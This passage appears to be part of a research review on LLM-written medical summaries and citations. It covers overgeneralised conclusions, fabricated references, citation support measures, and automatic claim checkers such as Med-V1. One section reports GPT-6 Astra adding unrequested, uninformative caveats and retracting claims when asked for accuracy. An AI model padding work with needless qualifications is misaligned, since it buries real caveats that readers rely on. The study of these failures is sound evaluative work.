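Asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more common for every model in the table except Claude. Across all the abstract summaries, it raised the odds of a broad conclusion by a factor of 1.9. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test that explanation. The Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts. This does not rule out a difference, since 40% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries had a broad conclusion.

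For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had human summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, where specialists summarise new research for other doctors. Summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek drew significantly broader conclusions than the articles, while the human summaries did not. The odds ratio for broad conclusions in these models' summaries, compared with the human ones, was 4.85 (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so if 30% of the human summaries had a broad conclusion, about 68% of the models' summaries would, which is a little over twice the human rate rather than five times.

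The coding also classified sentences by their grammar, without checking whether they were true. "Metformin lowers blood sugar" is generic and in the present tense, and dozens of trials support it. Reference pages consist largely of such sentences, so a good page would score badly on this measure. A page can mislead readers when it states one trial's result in the same grammatical form as a settled fact, because they then cannot tell the two apart.

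Peters and Chin-Yee suggest making models report results in the past tense, but this may not help patients much. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that laypeople took past-tense conclusions to apply much more widely than psychologists and biomedical researchers did. Stating who was studied and for how long is probably a better safeguard than using the past tense.

*Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* (Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) found unsupported statements to be much rarer in LLM summaries of prostate cancer research (9.6% of the facts extracted) than in plain-language summaries written by people (40.6%). These figures are better evidence that people add context than that models are more faithful, because the check used only each paper's title and abstract. It would have counted a detail from the full paper, or an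 explanation of a term, as unsupported. The two groups also summarised different papers for different readers, and a panel of LLMs did the judging.

### Newer models

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to repeating the earlier work on newer models, though it examines certainty, which is slightly different from scope. Models reworded single sentences from research papers and radiology reports, and another LLM judged whether each new version sounded more or less certain. In one case, a model turned a possible sign of lung disease on a chest X-ray into a definite one. The judging LLM matched the average opinion of 129 people better than a typical individual did, though people agreed only weakly with each other.

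The table shows the newest models in the study. Each figure for less certain rewrites is the total minus the figure for more certain ones.

| Model | Research finding rewritten as news: more certain / less certain | Radiology sentence paraphrased: more certain / less certain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% / 24% | 17% / 10% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% / 20% | 16% / 3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15% / 31% | 16% / 3% |

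The first column probably overstates the problem for a reference page, because news writing encourages confident language. A more relevant test used 500 whole abstracts and included a task that imitated a literature review. Five smaller models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims, and they increased it 3 to 11 times as often as they decreased it. Belem and colleagues did not check that version of the judge against human judgments.

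Revising a draft repeatedly can make the problem worse. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased radiology sentences, 20% were worded with more certainty than the original after one round and 40% after five. When it paraphrased research findings, most of the change came in the first round.

Instructions helped somewhat. When Belem and colleagues told the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original level of certainty, the share of altered rewrites fell from 64% to 42% for news and from 51% to 40% for paraphrases. Increases and decreases in certainty were then about equally common, so the instructions removed most of the bias.

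The two studies had conflicting results on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Peters and Chin-Yee found that setting it to zero cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%. Belem and colleagues found that the same setting led to more changes in certainty, mostly increases. The studies measured different things in different models, so neither result is a safe basis for choosing a temperature.

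Some of the excess confidence may come from the source, because many systems retrieve only abstracts. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) used an LLM to rate how strongly articles in eight journals stated their main result. In six of the journals, including those on healthcare and molecular science, the claim was weakest in the discussion section. A summary that reproduces the abstract perfectly could therefore still sound more confident than the paper's discussion. The study used only one model for the ratings, and its journals all came from one publisher.

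The most recent OpenAI models can make the opposite mistake and add qualifications that their sources don't support. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers to hold up under peer review, then counted the qualifications that had no basis in the material the model had received. In paragraphs that analysed results, the human text contained 0.04 of these per 100 words and GPT-6 Astra's contained 1.30, while Claude Opus 5.5 stayed close to the human level. GPT-6 Astra also retracted 7.9% of the original claims, which other models almost never did.

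None of this happened when the prompt asked only for polishing. A request for scientific accuracy was enough to cause it, even without any mention of reviewers. Such a request leads GPT-6 Astra to add caveats, whereas in the 2025 study it made most models' claims broader.

Two PhD students compared some of the rewrites with the full papers. Most of the retractions corrected overstatements, but most of the added qualifications gave a careful reader no new information. On a drug page, readers could miss an important caveat, such as a trial's exclusion of people with kidney disease, among many uninformative ones. Liao and colleagues did not test medicine, so the effect may differ there.

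### A benchmark built on source paragraphs

These studies compare the strength of claims, whereas Colelough, Bartels and Demner-Fushman (2026), in *Quantifying Hallucinations in Large Language Models on Medical Textbooks*, tried to count unsupported content of every kind. They had Llama-70B-Instruct write a question and answer from each of a set of paragraphs in public-domain medical textbooks. Medically trained reviewers then checked the questions and answers against the paragraphs.

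Of 5,543 answers, 1,090 (19.7%) contained an error, even though the paragraph was in the model's prompt. Reviewers gave 98.8% of the items the top score for relevance to general practice, so an answer could look appropriate to a clinician and still be wrong.

The stated aim was to count any content that the paragraph doesn't support, but the formal definition of an error also includes false, irrelevant and nonsensical content and failures to follow instructions. So 19.7% is probably higher than the rate of unsupported claims alone.

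In a second experiment, clinicians ranked answers from eight models and labelled each one good, okay or bad. The error rate fell from 27.1% for a model with 1 billion parameters to 9.3% for one with 70 billion, and the share of bad answers fell from 15.4% to 4.1%. The paper has no table of rates for the individual models, and the six public models it names all have at least 10 billion parameters, so it isn't clear which model had the 27.1% error rate. The models also seem to have answered without seeing the paragraphs. If so, this experiment tested their memory more than their faithfulness to a source.

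Complete lists, such as the list of contraindications a drug page needs, were especially hard for the models to produce. When asked for all the contraindications to metformin, six of the eight models left out real ones or added unsupported ones.

Clinicians tended to prefer the models that made fewer errors. The rank correlation between a model's error rate and its average usefulness score was −0.71, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. With only eight models, this could be due to chance (p = 0.058). Colelough and colleagues also derived the error rates partly from the clinicians' own labels and rankings, so some of the correlation comes from how the rates were calculated. When two clinicians ranked the same eight answers, their rankings had little in common, although they agreed fairly well on which answers were good or bad. A preference for faithful answers is plausible, but this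 experiment is weak evidence for it.

### Trial summaries for three audiences

A page may have to serve both doctors and patients, and simpler language might make it less accurate. Williams (2026) tested this in *Faithful by Design* with 200 completed trials in cancer, mental health and type 2 diabetes. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote three summaries of every trial, one for healthcare providers, one for patients and one for payers, such as insurers, for a total of 1,800 summaries of 150 to 200 words. Each prompt contained the trial's registry record and an instruction to use nothing else.

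One person scored 51 of the summaries on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The summaries did by far the worst on avoiding unsupported claims, with an average of 1.55. They averaged 2.29 on factual accuracy, which covers numbers such as effect sizes, and 2.71 on balanced reporting of good and bad results. So the models usually reported the results in the record tolerably well, but kept adding claims that the record didn't contain, despite the instruction.

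Faithfulness hardly varied by audience. Summaries for patients did slightly worse on unsupported claims, which fits the idea that simpler explanations require adding more to the source material. But the 51 summaries were split across three models and three audiences, leaving only five or six for each combination, too few to reveal anything but a large difference.

Williams then retrieved ten related PubMed abstracts for each trial and added them to the prompt as background. An automatic entailment check scored summaries written with and without the abstracts. With them, the estimated probability that the trial record supports a sentence rose by an average of 0.0125, from starting values between 0.16 and 0.25. The share of sentences that passed the check rose by 1.3 percentage points. With 1,800 pairs of summaries, even a difference this small is statistically significant.

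It's also unclear whether retrieval reduced unsupported claims. The automatic scores had almost no correlation (−0.06) with the human scores for such claims, so they could have missed a real improvement or decline. The small gain isn't surprising, since the model already had the relevant record. Extra abstracts give the model more to write about but don't stop it from adding claims they don't support.

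### Cancer treatment synopses and what they left out

The HemOnc.org comparison shows how the kinds of error differ between models. Rubinstein and colleagues had each model write synopses of six treatments for multiple myeloma and AL amyloidosis, a related disease in which abnormal proteins build up in organs. Two haematologists scored the synopses without knowing which model had written each one. Each figure in the table is the average of 12 ratings.

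| Model | Accuracy (out of 5) | Completeness (out of 5) | Hallucinations (4 = none, 1 = many) | Needed only minimal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 3.92 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 3.25 | 2.58 | 2.75 | 33% |
| Gemini 1.0 | 3.17 | 2.58 | 3.25 | 17% |
| Llama | 1.92 | 1.67 | 1.92 | 8% |

Neither reviewer found hallucinations in Claude's synopses, but a third of the ratings called for more than minimal editing, partly because evidence on toxicity was missing or understated.

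GPT-4 also mixed up groups of patients. It used the CASTOR trial in a synopsis about first treatment for myeloma, but the trial's participants had disease that had come back or stopped responding to earlier drugs.

The reviewers agreed reasonably well on accuracy (a kappa of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance) but less well on hallucinations (0.36). For talquetamab, one of the newer drugs, their agreement on accuracy was slightly worse than chance. The distinction between inventing facts and omitting them still applies, but the ranking is weak evidence about current systems because all four models are now several generations old and wrote without retrieved sources.

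Models omit less when the prompt lists what to include. In *Trial Files*, Zorcic, Bartsch and colleagues (2026) describe a newsletter for hospital doctors that uses an LLM to summarise trial abstracts. At first the prompt was little more than a request for a summary, and only 44.8% of 96 test summaries gave the correct number of participants. A new prompt named the items to report and told the model to leave out any that the abstract didn't contain. Accuracy rose to 85.4% for the number of participants, and from 59.7% to 92.2% for blinding (whether participants or staff knew who got which treatment). An item counted as accurate only if it was present and correct, so much of the gain probably came from fewer omissions. Four of the summaries contained information that wasn't in the abstract. The six items scored did not include side effects.

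Unlike a newsletter item, which has one source, a reference page has many. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* found that models were accurate at extracting data from trials and spotting errors, but unreliable at writing guideline text from several sources. They correctly predicted only 37% to 40% of a forthcoming update to a lymphoma guideline, even though the trial results behind it were already public. A page builder may therefore get better results by having the model extract a fixed list of facts from each study, including the harms it reports, before writing prose.

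## Citing sources: how often the reference supports the sentence

A fact that a model adds from memory usually appears next to a citation. *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about such a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is good enough for the reader's purpose. An ordinary reference list often shows only that the source exists.

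### Citing while writing, or afterwards

Most systems add citations in one of two ways. Some give the model numbered passages, which it cites as it writes each sentence. Others have the model write the text first, then search for a publication to attach to each sentence. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) found that 58% of retrieval-based methods search before writing and 18% attach sources afterwards.

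When a model cites while writing, it predicts the citation just as it predicts the rest of the text. Factual sentences in scientific articles usually carry a citation, so the model tends to add one regardless of where the sentence came from. If it explains from memory how a drug works, and one passage in the prompt is about that drug, it is likely to cite that passage. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes evidence for this from van Dort and Heuss, who examined the internals of a RAG model and found that whether it adds a citation is separate from whether it took the statement from the cited passage.

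Attaching references afterwards causes a different problem, because a search for the closest documents returns something even when nothing supports the sentence. In *MedCite*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe a similarity search that returned a paper on calitoxin for a sentence describing chlorotoxin as a peptide. Both are toxins, but the paper has no bearing on the claim. Keyword search matches names more strictly, and in their test its citations fully supported 78% of statements, compared with 66% for similarity search.

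Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches on two sets of biomedical questions, BioASQ and PubMedQA. The table gives their results for GPT-4o. The citation score is an F1 that combines the share of statements that are fully supported by their citations with the share of citations that support at least part of their statement.

| Method | BioASQ: correct answers | BioASQ: citation score | PubMedQA: correct answers | PubMedQA: citation score |
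|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, then cite while writing | 93% | 52 | 76% | 56 |
| Write from memory, then attach references | 88% | 80 | 51% | 79 |
| Search, cite while writing, then search again for each statement | 93% | 84 | 76% | 86 |

In the middle row for PubMedQA, barely half the answers were correct, yet the citations scored 79, so a page with good references may still be wrong. An LLM did the judging, and the best model Wang and colleagues considered as a judge reached a kappa of only 0.62 with doctors, so small differences in the table mean little. The gap between the first two rows is too large to dismiss for that reason.

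*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) found more of a trade-off, using a small Llama model on mostly non-medical material. On a set of fact-checking claims, citing while writing scored 94% for correctness but produced only 27% of the citations in the answer key. Attaching references afterwards scored 75% and produced 74% of them. The two studies differ on which method gives more accurate citations, perhaps because their models and tasks differed so much. Using both methods, as in the last row of the table, avoids the choice but requires an extra search for every statement.

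### How fabricated references arise

A model without retrieved documents has to produce references from memory. It can easily predict a plausible title, a suitable journal and a recent year, but the exact title of a rarely cited paper is much harder to predict, and the model can write a convincing substitute. In 2023, *Accuracy of Chatbots in Citing Journal Articles* reported that 98.1% of the journal references it checked from GPT-3.5 were fake, as were 20.6% of those from GPT-4. Narrow topics tended to have more fakes than broad ones.

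In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models. They took 69 passages from biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked the models to supply it without searching the web. A program then looked for every title in PubMed and three other indexes. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that the search could not find, 30.9% named a real paper and gave an identifier that led to it, and 12.0% named a real paper without such an identifier. The models declined to answer in the remaining 1.7%.

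The five models released in 2026 fabricated references 35.3% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of any model, 10.2%, largely because it declined 52.1% of the requests. When it answered, it fabricated 21.3% of its references.

References to real papers also had wrong details. Among the references with a working identifier, the journal was correct in 97.1% and the year in 95.8%, but the author list in only 51.7%. Typically the first author was correct and the model had invented the others. Some responses paired a real title with the identifier of an unrelated paper, such as a study of fat tissue around the heart with the PubMed number of a paper on orthodontics. *Med-V1* (2026) describes a similar case, in which GPT-5 supported a claim about skin moisturisers by citing the number of an article on keyhole-surgery imaging. PubMed numbers are unrelated to a paper's content, so a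 model that has not memorised one can only guess it.

*GhostCite* (2026) reports that, in tests on computer science topics, the share of invented references rose with the stated year of publication, from 28% for 2000 to 99% for 2025. When the researchers repeated a request, the models tended to return the same famous papers but different invented ones. This pattern fits how often papers appear in the training text, where famous ones appear many times and recent or obscure ones may appear rarely or not at all. The risk of invented references is therefore greatest for pages on rare diseases and little-studied genes, where readers are also least likely to know the literature.

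Without search access, newer models may produce more invented references per answer because they cite more. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) tested models on mathematical problems without internet access, and those released in 2026 cited far more than earlier models from the same companies. A possible explanation given in the paper is that training with search tools rewards models for citing, and that they keep citing when there is nothing to search. Nobody has tested this directly, but it suggests that if the search for a page fails or returns nothing, the program should stop instead of letting the model continue.

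Topaz and colleagues' figures probably overstate the problem for a retrieval system. Their models could not search, and 50 of the 69 passages had been published with a fabricated reference, so many of them may have had no obvious paper to cite. A page builder can nearly rule out fabrication by allowing the model to cite only the number of a retrieved document. The program then copies the title, authors and identifier from the database record. The model can still cite a real paper that doesn't support the sentence, which is a harder problem.

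### Measuring citation quality

TREC BioGen uses three measures of this. Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of TREC 2024 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track*, define the labels on which they rest. An article *supports* a sentence if something in it agrees with the sentence and nothing in it contradicts the sentence. It *contradicts* the sentence if it disagrees or states the opposite. A *neutral* article is on the right topic but contains nothing to confirm or refute the sentence, and a *not relevant* article has no connection to it. From these labels:

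citation coverage = sentences with at least one supporting citation / all sentences

citation support rate = supporting citations / all citations

citation contradict rate = contradicting citations / all citations

Here is an invented summary of gout, with seven citations to imaginary articles.

| Sentence | Cited articles and their labels |
|---|---|
| "Gout is a form of arthritis in which urate crystals build up in the joints." | A supports, B supports |
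| "The first attack often affects the big toe." | C supports |
| "Allopurinol lowers the level of urate in the blood." | D supports, E neutral, F not relevant |
| "Drinking coffee raises the risk of gout." | G contradicts |
| "Most attacks pass within two weeks." | None |

Three of the five sentences have a supporting citation, so coverage is 60%. Four of the seven citations support their sentence, so the support rate is 57%. One contradicts its sentence, so the contradict rate is 14%. The other two are neutral or irrelevant.

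Coverage and support rate can differ because coverage is a percentage of sentences and support rate is a percentage of citations. If an editor deletes articles E, F and G, the support rate rises to 100%, but coverage stays at 60% because no sentence gains support. The reader loses the only clue that the claim about coffee is wrong. Keeping only article C would also give a support rate of 100%, with coverage of just 20%. Conversely, if every sentence has three citations and only one of them supports it, coverage is 100% and the support rate is 33%.

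### SourceCheckup

The best-known measurement of citations in medical answers comes from *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, April 2025). Their program, SourceCheckup, works in four steps.

1. An LLM writes medical questions of the kind that people ask online, starting from existing reference texts.
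2. The model under test answers each question and lists its sources.
3. A program splits the answer into separate statements.
4. GPT-4 compares each statement with the sources and decides whether they support it.

Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), by four of the researchers, describes how they checked the last step in an earlier version of the study. Doctors reviewed hundreds of statements alongside their sources. GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' consensus 88% of the time, more often than the doctors agreed with one another. This is good evidence that GPT-4 could stand in for a doctor on this task, but the doctors' disagreement also means that the correct label is sometimes a matter of opinion.

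The published study covered seven models, 800 questions and about 58,000 statement-source pairs. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by their sources, and some sources contradicted the statements. GPT-4o with web search was among the better systems, but about 30% of its statements lacked support, and nearly half of its responses contained at least one such statement.

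In the earlier version, the researchers used a fairly generous rule that counted a statement as supported if any source in the same response supported it, even one cited for something else. BioGen's coverage measure credits only citations attached to the sentence itself.

Two of the errors that Stanford HAI describes would be hard for a reader to notice. GPT-4 with retrieval wrote that the criteria for diagnosing gambling addiction apply equally to all groups, and cited a study whose conclusion was the opposite. It also recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, in which the current flows one way, but the source covered only biphasic defibrillators. In those, the current flows both ways and less energy is needed, so the type of defibrillator affects the dose.

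The results for GPT-4o also show that its errors cluster in some responses. If each response had five statements, and each statement independently had a 70% chance of support, about 17% of responses (0.7^5) would be fully supported. The actual share was a little over half. Independent errors could produce that figure only if a typical response had about two statements, since 0.7^2 is 49%. If all the unsupported statements were in half the responses, and the responses were of similar length, about 60% of the statements in that half would lack support.

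Part of the clustering probably comes from the questions. In the earlier version, the models did worst on questions from a Reddit forum where members of the public ask doctors for advice. Sources fully supported only 30% of the answers that GPT-4 with retrieval gave to these questions. The models did better on questions from the Mayo Clinic's patient pages and from UpToDate, a reference work for doctors. Topic summaries are more like these reference texts than like a forum, which is mildly encouraging. Because unsupported sentences cluster, an editor who finds one has good reason to check the rest of the page.

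### Measurements of newer models

GPT-4o is now several generations old. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested fourteen models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, on a stricter task. The models answered 222 clinical questions from four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. After each claim, they had to give a supporting quote, word for word, from the guideline. A program checked that the quote was in the guideline, and an LLM judged whether it supported every part of the claim.

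The table shows seven of the models. Each figure is a share of all the claims that the model made.

| Model | Has an exact quote | Quote fully supports the claim | Guideline sections support the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 78% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 76% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 74% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 37% | 85% |
| Kimi K3 | 98% | 33% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% | 25% | 39% |
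| GPT-4.1-mini | 36% | 13% | 29% |

The last column includes claims whose quotes fell short but whose missing evidence the judging model found elsewhere in the sections the summarizing model had read. So for most of the larger models, the main weakness was in choosing quotes. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should take low-dose aspirin "from 12 weeks' gestation" to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. Its quote recommended the aspirin but did not include a starting date. Of the 401 shortfalls that the study classified for Claude Opus 5, 347 were additions like this one that the quote did not cover, and 40 made a recommendation sound stronger than it was.

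Longer claims were harder to support with a quote, and the Claude models wrote more of them. But Claude Opus 5 scored below GPT-5.4 on claims of every length, so length explains only part of the difference. Telling the models that their quotes must cover every point of a claim improved most models' scores but did not eliminate the difference.

The LLM's verdicts were fairly reliable. Two of the researchers labelled 70 cases without seeing its verdicts, and its agreement with each of them (kappas of 0.86 and 0.81) was about as high as their agreement with each other (0.85). The figures in the last column are less certain because the same LLM both looked for the missing evidence and decided whether it was sufficient.

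The strong models' higher scores, 85% to 93% against 70% for GPT-4o, may mean that citations have improved, but Zhang and colleagues also gave their models an easier task. They had an LLM write the questions from the guidelines, so the guidelines always contained the answers, and a good search gave each model the relevant sections.

Results on the open web are much worse. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested deep research agents on general topics. These agents run many web searches and write a long report with citations. For the leading companies' models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were relevant to the claim. But the pages supported the facts in only 39% to 77% of cases, with GPT-5.4 at 48% and Claude Opus 4.5 highest, so finding a page on the right subject does little to show that the sentence is correct.

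Cited sources supported the agents' claims less often when the agents searched more. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported facts dropped from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were relevant. The researchers suspect that models confuse sources when they have too many to combine. That would be a problem for topic summaries, which need broad searches to avoid missing much of the literature.

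The low figures may understate how often the citations support the sentences, because of two scoring rules. The first applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, so a sentence could fail because it was checked against a page meant only for a later sentence. The second counted a fact as unsupported when the judge was unsure. Both rules stayed the same regardless of the number of searches, but the first would lower scores more for longer reports with sparser citations.

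### Expert-judged answers in TREC BioGen 2025

In the 2025 round of TREC BioGen, systems answered 30 health questions from members of the public, citing PubMed abstracts. Each answer could have up to 250 words, with up to three citations per sentence. Human experts checked the citations, and Gupta and colleagues report complete judgements for 17 entries, including the organisers' own baseline.

Experts accepted between 80% and 100% of each entry's answers, and they accepted every answer from nine entries. An answer only had to address the question at least partly, and it did not need good references. The citations varied far more, with support rates from 23% to 92% and coverage from 31% to 88%.

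The table shows five of the entries. The last column gives the share of relevant articles that each entry cited, out of all those found by any entry.

| Entry | Accepted answers | Coverage | Support rate | Contradict rate | Relevant articles cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAmsterdam, Llama 8B | 100% | 74% | 92% | 3% | 5% |
| UAmsterdam, Llama 70B | 100% | 88% | 79% | 2% | 6% |
| HLTCOE, GPT-5 | 100% | 75% | 70% | 5% | 14% |
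| UDInfo | 100% | 53% | 69% | 1% | 6% |
| Uniud, Llama 8B, similarity search | 93% | 31% | 23% | 3% | 3% |

Of the two UAmsterdam entries, the smaller model's citations more often supported the sentences they were attached to, but it left about a quarter of its sentences without support. The larger model supported more of its sentences but also gave more citations that didn't support the text. Someone who checks a single reference benefits from a high support rate, while someone who relies on the whole page needs high coverage.

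All of UDInfo's answers were accepted, but nearly half of their sentences lacked a supporting citation. The answers may well have been correct, since models contain a lot of medical knowledge, but readers could not confirm them from the references.

Llama models with 8 billion parameters produced both the highest support rate and the lowest, so model size is evidently not the main factor. The obvious difference is in the articles they cited, 97% of which were relevant for UAmsterdam and 50% for Uniud. Uniud's other two entries used the same model with keyword search, and adding a re-ranking step to the search raised coverage from 33% to 47% and the support rate from 29% to 36%.

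The 2024 round, which used 65 questions, produced a similar split between the measures. The entry with the best coverage, 92%, had a support rate of 74%. It used a model to write the answer and then match each sentence to the retrieved articles. Another team's entry had the best support rate, 80%, with coverage of 83%.

These figures come from experts. An automatic judge scored the same 2025 entries considerably higher, so a system that checks its own citations may overestimate how often they support its sentences.

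As the last column of the table shows, an entry with a good support rate can still miss most of the relevant articles. The best entry cited only 14% of them, partly because of the length limit, and the worst cited 2%. The measure counts an article as relevant whether it supports, contradicts or is neutral towards the sentence that cites it, so the missing articles could include the ones that would change the answer. The entries also missed more than these figures show, because the measure leaves out relevant articles that no entry cited.

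However, citing more widely can come with a lower support rate. In 2024, the entry that cited the largest share of the relevant articles, 24%, had a support rate of 63%, well below the best. Tuning a system for support rate alone may therefore produce pages that cite only a few papers.

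## Checking claims automatically

Experts can read every citation in a few hundred short answers, but not in thousands of drug and gene pages. For those, a builder needs a program. Most checkers work in four steps:

1. **Split.** An LLM breaks the text into claims.
2. **Find evidence.** For each claim, the program fetches the cited paper, the passages that the writing model used, or the results of a new search.
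3. **Compare.** An entailment check reads the claim alongside the evidence. It estimates the probability that the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or does not address it, and the most probable verdict wins.
4. **Score.** The program divides the number of supported claims by the number of all claims.

What an automatic check measures depends on the evidence it uses. Checking a claim against the cited paper shows whether the paper supports it. *DAHL* (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2024) used a model with web search to label each claim true or false, so its score estimates whether the claims are true. Neither kind of check can detect a harmful omission, and a check against the cited paper will pass an outdated claim if the paper is equally outdated.

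### How splitting changes the score

Suppose a page on metformin cites the Cardinal Health label for this sentence: "Metformin treats type 2 diabetes in adults and in children aged ten and over, at up to 2,550 mg a day, but people with an eGFR below 30 must not take it." The only error is the maximum dose for children, which is 2,000 mg a day. The score depends on how the program splits the sentence into claims.

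| Split | Claims | Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The whole sentence | 0 of 1 | 0% |
| Every claim keeps its conditions | It treats type 2 diabetes in adults. It treats type 2 diabetes in children aged ten and over. Adults can take up to 2,550 mg a day. Children aged ten and over can take up to 2,550 mg a day. People with an eGFR below 30 must not take it. | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| The dose loses its age groups | As above, but with one claim about the dose: the maximum is 2,550 mg a day. | 4 of 4 | 100% |
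| Some claims repeat others | The five claims from the second split, plus: it is a treatment. It treats diabetes. It treats type 2 diabetes. Some adults can take it. Some people must not take it. | 9 of 10 | 90% |

The third split is the most dangerous. The shortened claim matches the adult limit, so the error disappears before the comparison starts.

Programs that split answers into claims do make these mistakes. In *MedScore*, Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) ran three splitting methods on 300 answers to medical questions from Reddit. FActScore, a popular method designed for biographies, produced an average of 28.6 claims per answer, compared with 13.6 for their own method, MedScore, and 3.9 for VeriScore. They labelled the claims from three of the answers by hand and found that only 14 of FActScore's 75 claims were usable, compared with 28 of MedScore's 39 and 9 of VeriScore's 10.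 For example, FActScore turned a sentence beginning "If the tests are rare or uncommon" into the claim that the tests are rare. VeriScore made few such errors, but it produced no claims for 15% of the answers, although they all contained medical information.

Three answers are a very small sample, and a reference page has less of the sympathy and personal advice that FActScore handled poorly. But conditions on age, dose and kidney function are at least as common on a drug page as in those answers, and a careless split of the text into separate claims drops them.

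In *MedRAGChecker*, Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026) inspected 50 lists of claims from their own splitting models. Twelve lists split one fact into several claims, eight left several facts in one claim, and three contained a claim that was not in the answer. They regard the extra claims as harmless, and across their tests the number of claims had little relation to the score (a correlation of 0.14). This is reassuring for comparing systems, but on a single page, repeats of a correct claim can still reduce an error's effect on the score, as in the last row of the table.

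### Med-V1, a checker small enough for large collections

The entailment check has to run once for every claim, so researchers at the US National Library of Medicine built Med-V1, a pair of models with only 3 billion parameters each, to do it with little compute.

Researchers took a million PubMed articles and had GPT-4o-mini write two claims for each, one that the article should support and one that it should refute. A search then found ten related articles for every claim. GPT-4o-mini scored each pair of claim and article from −2 (strong contradiction) to +2 (strong agreement). If a claim's articles received mixed scores, two stronger models scored those pairs too. The researchers kept a pair when two of the three models gave the same score and the third was within one point. This left 1.5 million pairs for training.

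Three people with biomedical training each scored 100 of the pairs, then settled on a joint answer. The training label matched the joint answer in 74 cases, while the individuals' first answers matched it in 54, 57 and 69. The models had already agreed on these pairs, so the labels may be less accurate for harder pairs.

*Med-V1* reports accuracy on 14,274 pairs from five existing test sets. Both versions chose the right verdict about 73% of the time, up from 51% before training. Much larger models, including GPT-5, scored between 72% and 74%.

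This similarity is partly due to errors in the test sets. Two reviewers examined 200 of Med-V1's supposed mistakes and found that in 139, its verdict was defensible or the claim was badly written. They did not check the verdicts counted as correct, some of which may also be wrong, so the true accuracy could be higher or lower than 73%.

One of the defensible verdicts shows why claims should be split before checking. A claim listed four treatments for post-traumatic stress disorder, but the source covered only two. Med-V1 reasonably gave a verdict of partial agreement, which the scoring counts as support. On a reference page, the two treatments without evidence would therefore be marked as supported unless the program had split the sentence first. Other mistakes were plainly the model's own. Med-V1 labeled the claim that fever-related seizures make epilepsy more likely to develop as supported,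 even though it wrote in its explanation that the source did not directly confirm this.

The researchers used Med-V1 to measure how the requested citation format affects a model's references. GPT-4o and GPT-5 answered 40 medical questions without retrieved documents. Each prompt asked for one of seven formats: five ordinary reference styles, PubMed numbers, or DOIs, the permanent identifiers that publishers assign to articles. A program tried to match each reference to a PubMed article, and Med-V1 compared the claim with the article's title and abstract.

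| Format | References matched to an article | GPT-4o: matched references that don't support the claim | GPT-5: matched references that don't support the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLM, AMA, Vancouver, APA or MLA style | 45–83% | 43–56% | 45–53% |
| PubMed number | 100% | 96% | 86% |
| DOI | A minority | Over 80% | 48% |

The PubMed numbers all led to an article, but nearly always the wrong one. APA and MLA references matched an article about half the time or less, and the other three ordinary styles did so 61% to 83% of the time. A builder who tested only whether references exist would therefore have chosen PubMed numbers, the worst format.

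In the ordinary styles, GPT-5 was no more reliable per reference than GPT-4o, but it wrote 19 to 36 claims with citations per answer, compared with GPT-4o's 5 to 7. Because the error rates were similar, GPT-5's answers left readers with many more unsupported claims to find. In every format, both models averaged fewer supported claims per answer than the 10.3 claims in the experts' answers.

These rates are probably somewhat too high, since a paper may support a claim in its full text but not in its abstract. Like Topaz and colleagues' figures, they apply only to models writing from memory.

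The researchers also used Med-V1 to check human writing. They collected 6,152 clinical guideline articles published from 2015 to 2025 and extracted about 57,000 statements that each cite a single source. Med-V1 judged that the source supported 54% of the statements at least partly and contradicted about 5% (some 2,700). For most of the rest, the source's abstract was not enough to decide either way.

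Two reviewers read 100 of the supposed contradictions and confirmed 32. The others included badly worded statements, details missing from the abstract and errors by Med-V1. Of the confirmed cases, 17 concerned whether a treatment works. One guideline stated that exercise before a knee replacement improved physical function 12 weeks after surgery, but the trial it cited found no lasting benefit over that period.

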